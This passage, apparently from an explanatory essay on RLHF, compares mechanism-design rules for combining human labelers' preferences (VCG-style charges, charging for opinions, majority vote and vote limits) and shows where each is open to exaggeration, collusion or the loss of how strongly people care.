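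Charges don't prevent collusion. If clinics 2 and 3 each falsely claim that brief answers are worth \$20,000, brief answers win. Neither clinic pays anything, because brief answers would have won with the other's claim alone.

### Charging labelers for their opinions

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to labelers. Each labeler splits 100% among the answers according to how much they like each one, and wants the combined result to be close to their own split.

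One way to combine the reports is to take the lowest share that anyone gives each answer and rescale so the shares add up to 100%. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and one labeler gives A 60% while everyone else gives it 20%. The lowest shares are 20% for A and 40% for B, so A ends up with a third. If the first labeler reports 87% for A instead, the lowest share for B drops to 13%, and A ends up with about 60%, the share that labeler wanted.

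To prevent this, Park and colleagues choose the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. They charge each labeler for the distance their report adds between the result and the others' reports. In one version, distance is the KL divergence and the result is the plain average of the reports. The table shows the choices of a labeler whose honest report gives A 60%, when two others each give it 20%.

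| Report for A | Combined result | Distance from own view | Charge | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, copying the others | 20% | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 60%, honest | 33% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Honesty gives the smallest total loss. But this calculation assumes that one unit of distance matters to the labeler as much as one unit of money. If distance matters ten times as much, the three totals become 3.8, 1.6 and 0.7, and reporting 100% is best. If the labeler doesn't care about the model, copying the others is best because it is free. Many contractors may be in this position, and the company would then be paying for reports that don't reflect their own opinions.

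Park and colleagues suggest that a government agency could impose the charges as a tax, or a technology company could build them into labelers' pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A contractor would presumably want higher base pay before agreeing to be charged for disagreeing with other labelers.

### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Main assumptions | Who could use it | What it loses |
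|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | The model can set each feature independently | A company with many varied comparisons from each labeler | Strong preferences of a minority |
| Majority vote on each query | Two answers per query, and utility linear in known features | A company that can estimate every labeler's vote | Strong preferences of a minority |
| Random dictatorship | The same, with fixed chances of drawing each labeler | A company that wants each view to count in proportion to its support | Strength of preference, and part of the majority's gain |
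| Influence by accuracy | Outcomes reveal the truth, and labelers want influence for its own sake | A company that retrains often and can measure outcomes | Views that customers don't share |
| VCG-style charges | Clients value the model in money, and training finds the best policy | A provider with a few paying clients | An extra training run per client, and the influence of those who can't pay |
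| Charges for opinions | Everyone cares equally about the result, in money | An agency or company that can charge labelers | Strength of preference |

For an ordinary pool of contractors, voting by query is probably the easiest of these rules to justify, because it is easy to understand and needs neither payments nor outcomes. It doesn't protect against organized groups, and two minorities can trade votes so that each wins the query it cares about more.

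The rules that resist exaggeration without charging labelers also ignore how strongly labelers really feel, and on a single query this is unavoidable. If reporting a preference of 10 moved the model further than reporting 1, everyone with a preference of 1 would report 10. A strategyproof rule must therefore treat both reports alike, so the low-income students in the Pell Grant example cannot show how much they need the information.

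VCG charges can reveal how strongly people care because a false claim costs money. If one student gains \$10 from an answer that mentions the grant and four others each lose \$1, VCG correctly selects that answer and charges the first student \$4. But the charge falls on the student who needs financial aid, and a student who couldn't afford \$4 would have to do without the information. VCG measures willingness to pay, which tracks need only among people with similar means.

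When there are several queries, limiting how many each labeler may vote on can reveal something about how strongly they care, without payments. Suppose ten students, two of them low-income, vote on whether to mention the grant and on a second matter that the eight high-income students care about more. Each answer starts at 50%, and each vote moves it by 5 percentage points. If everyone votes on both, two students vote for mentioning the grant and eight vote against, so the chatbot mentions it 20% of the time. If each student may vote on only one, the low-income students choose the grant and the others choose the second matter, so the chatbot mentions the grant 60% of the time. Nobody can gain by lying, because each student's vote has the same effect whatever the others do. However, a query that nobody votes on stays at 50%, even if everyone agrees about it. The votes also show only what matters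 most to each student, so a student with a great deal at stake on the grant counts the same as one who cares about it only slightly more than the second matter.
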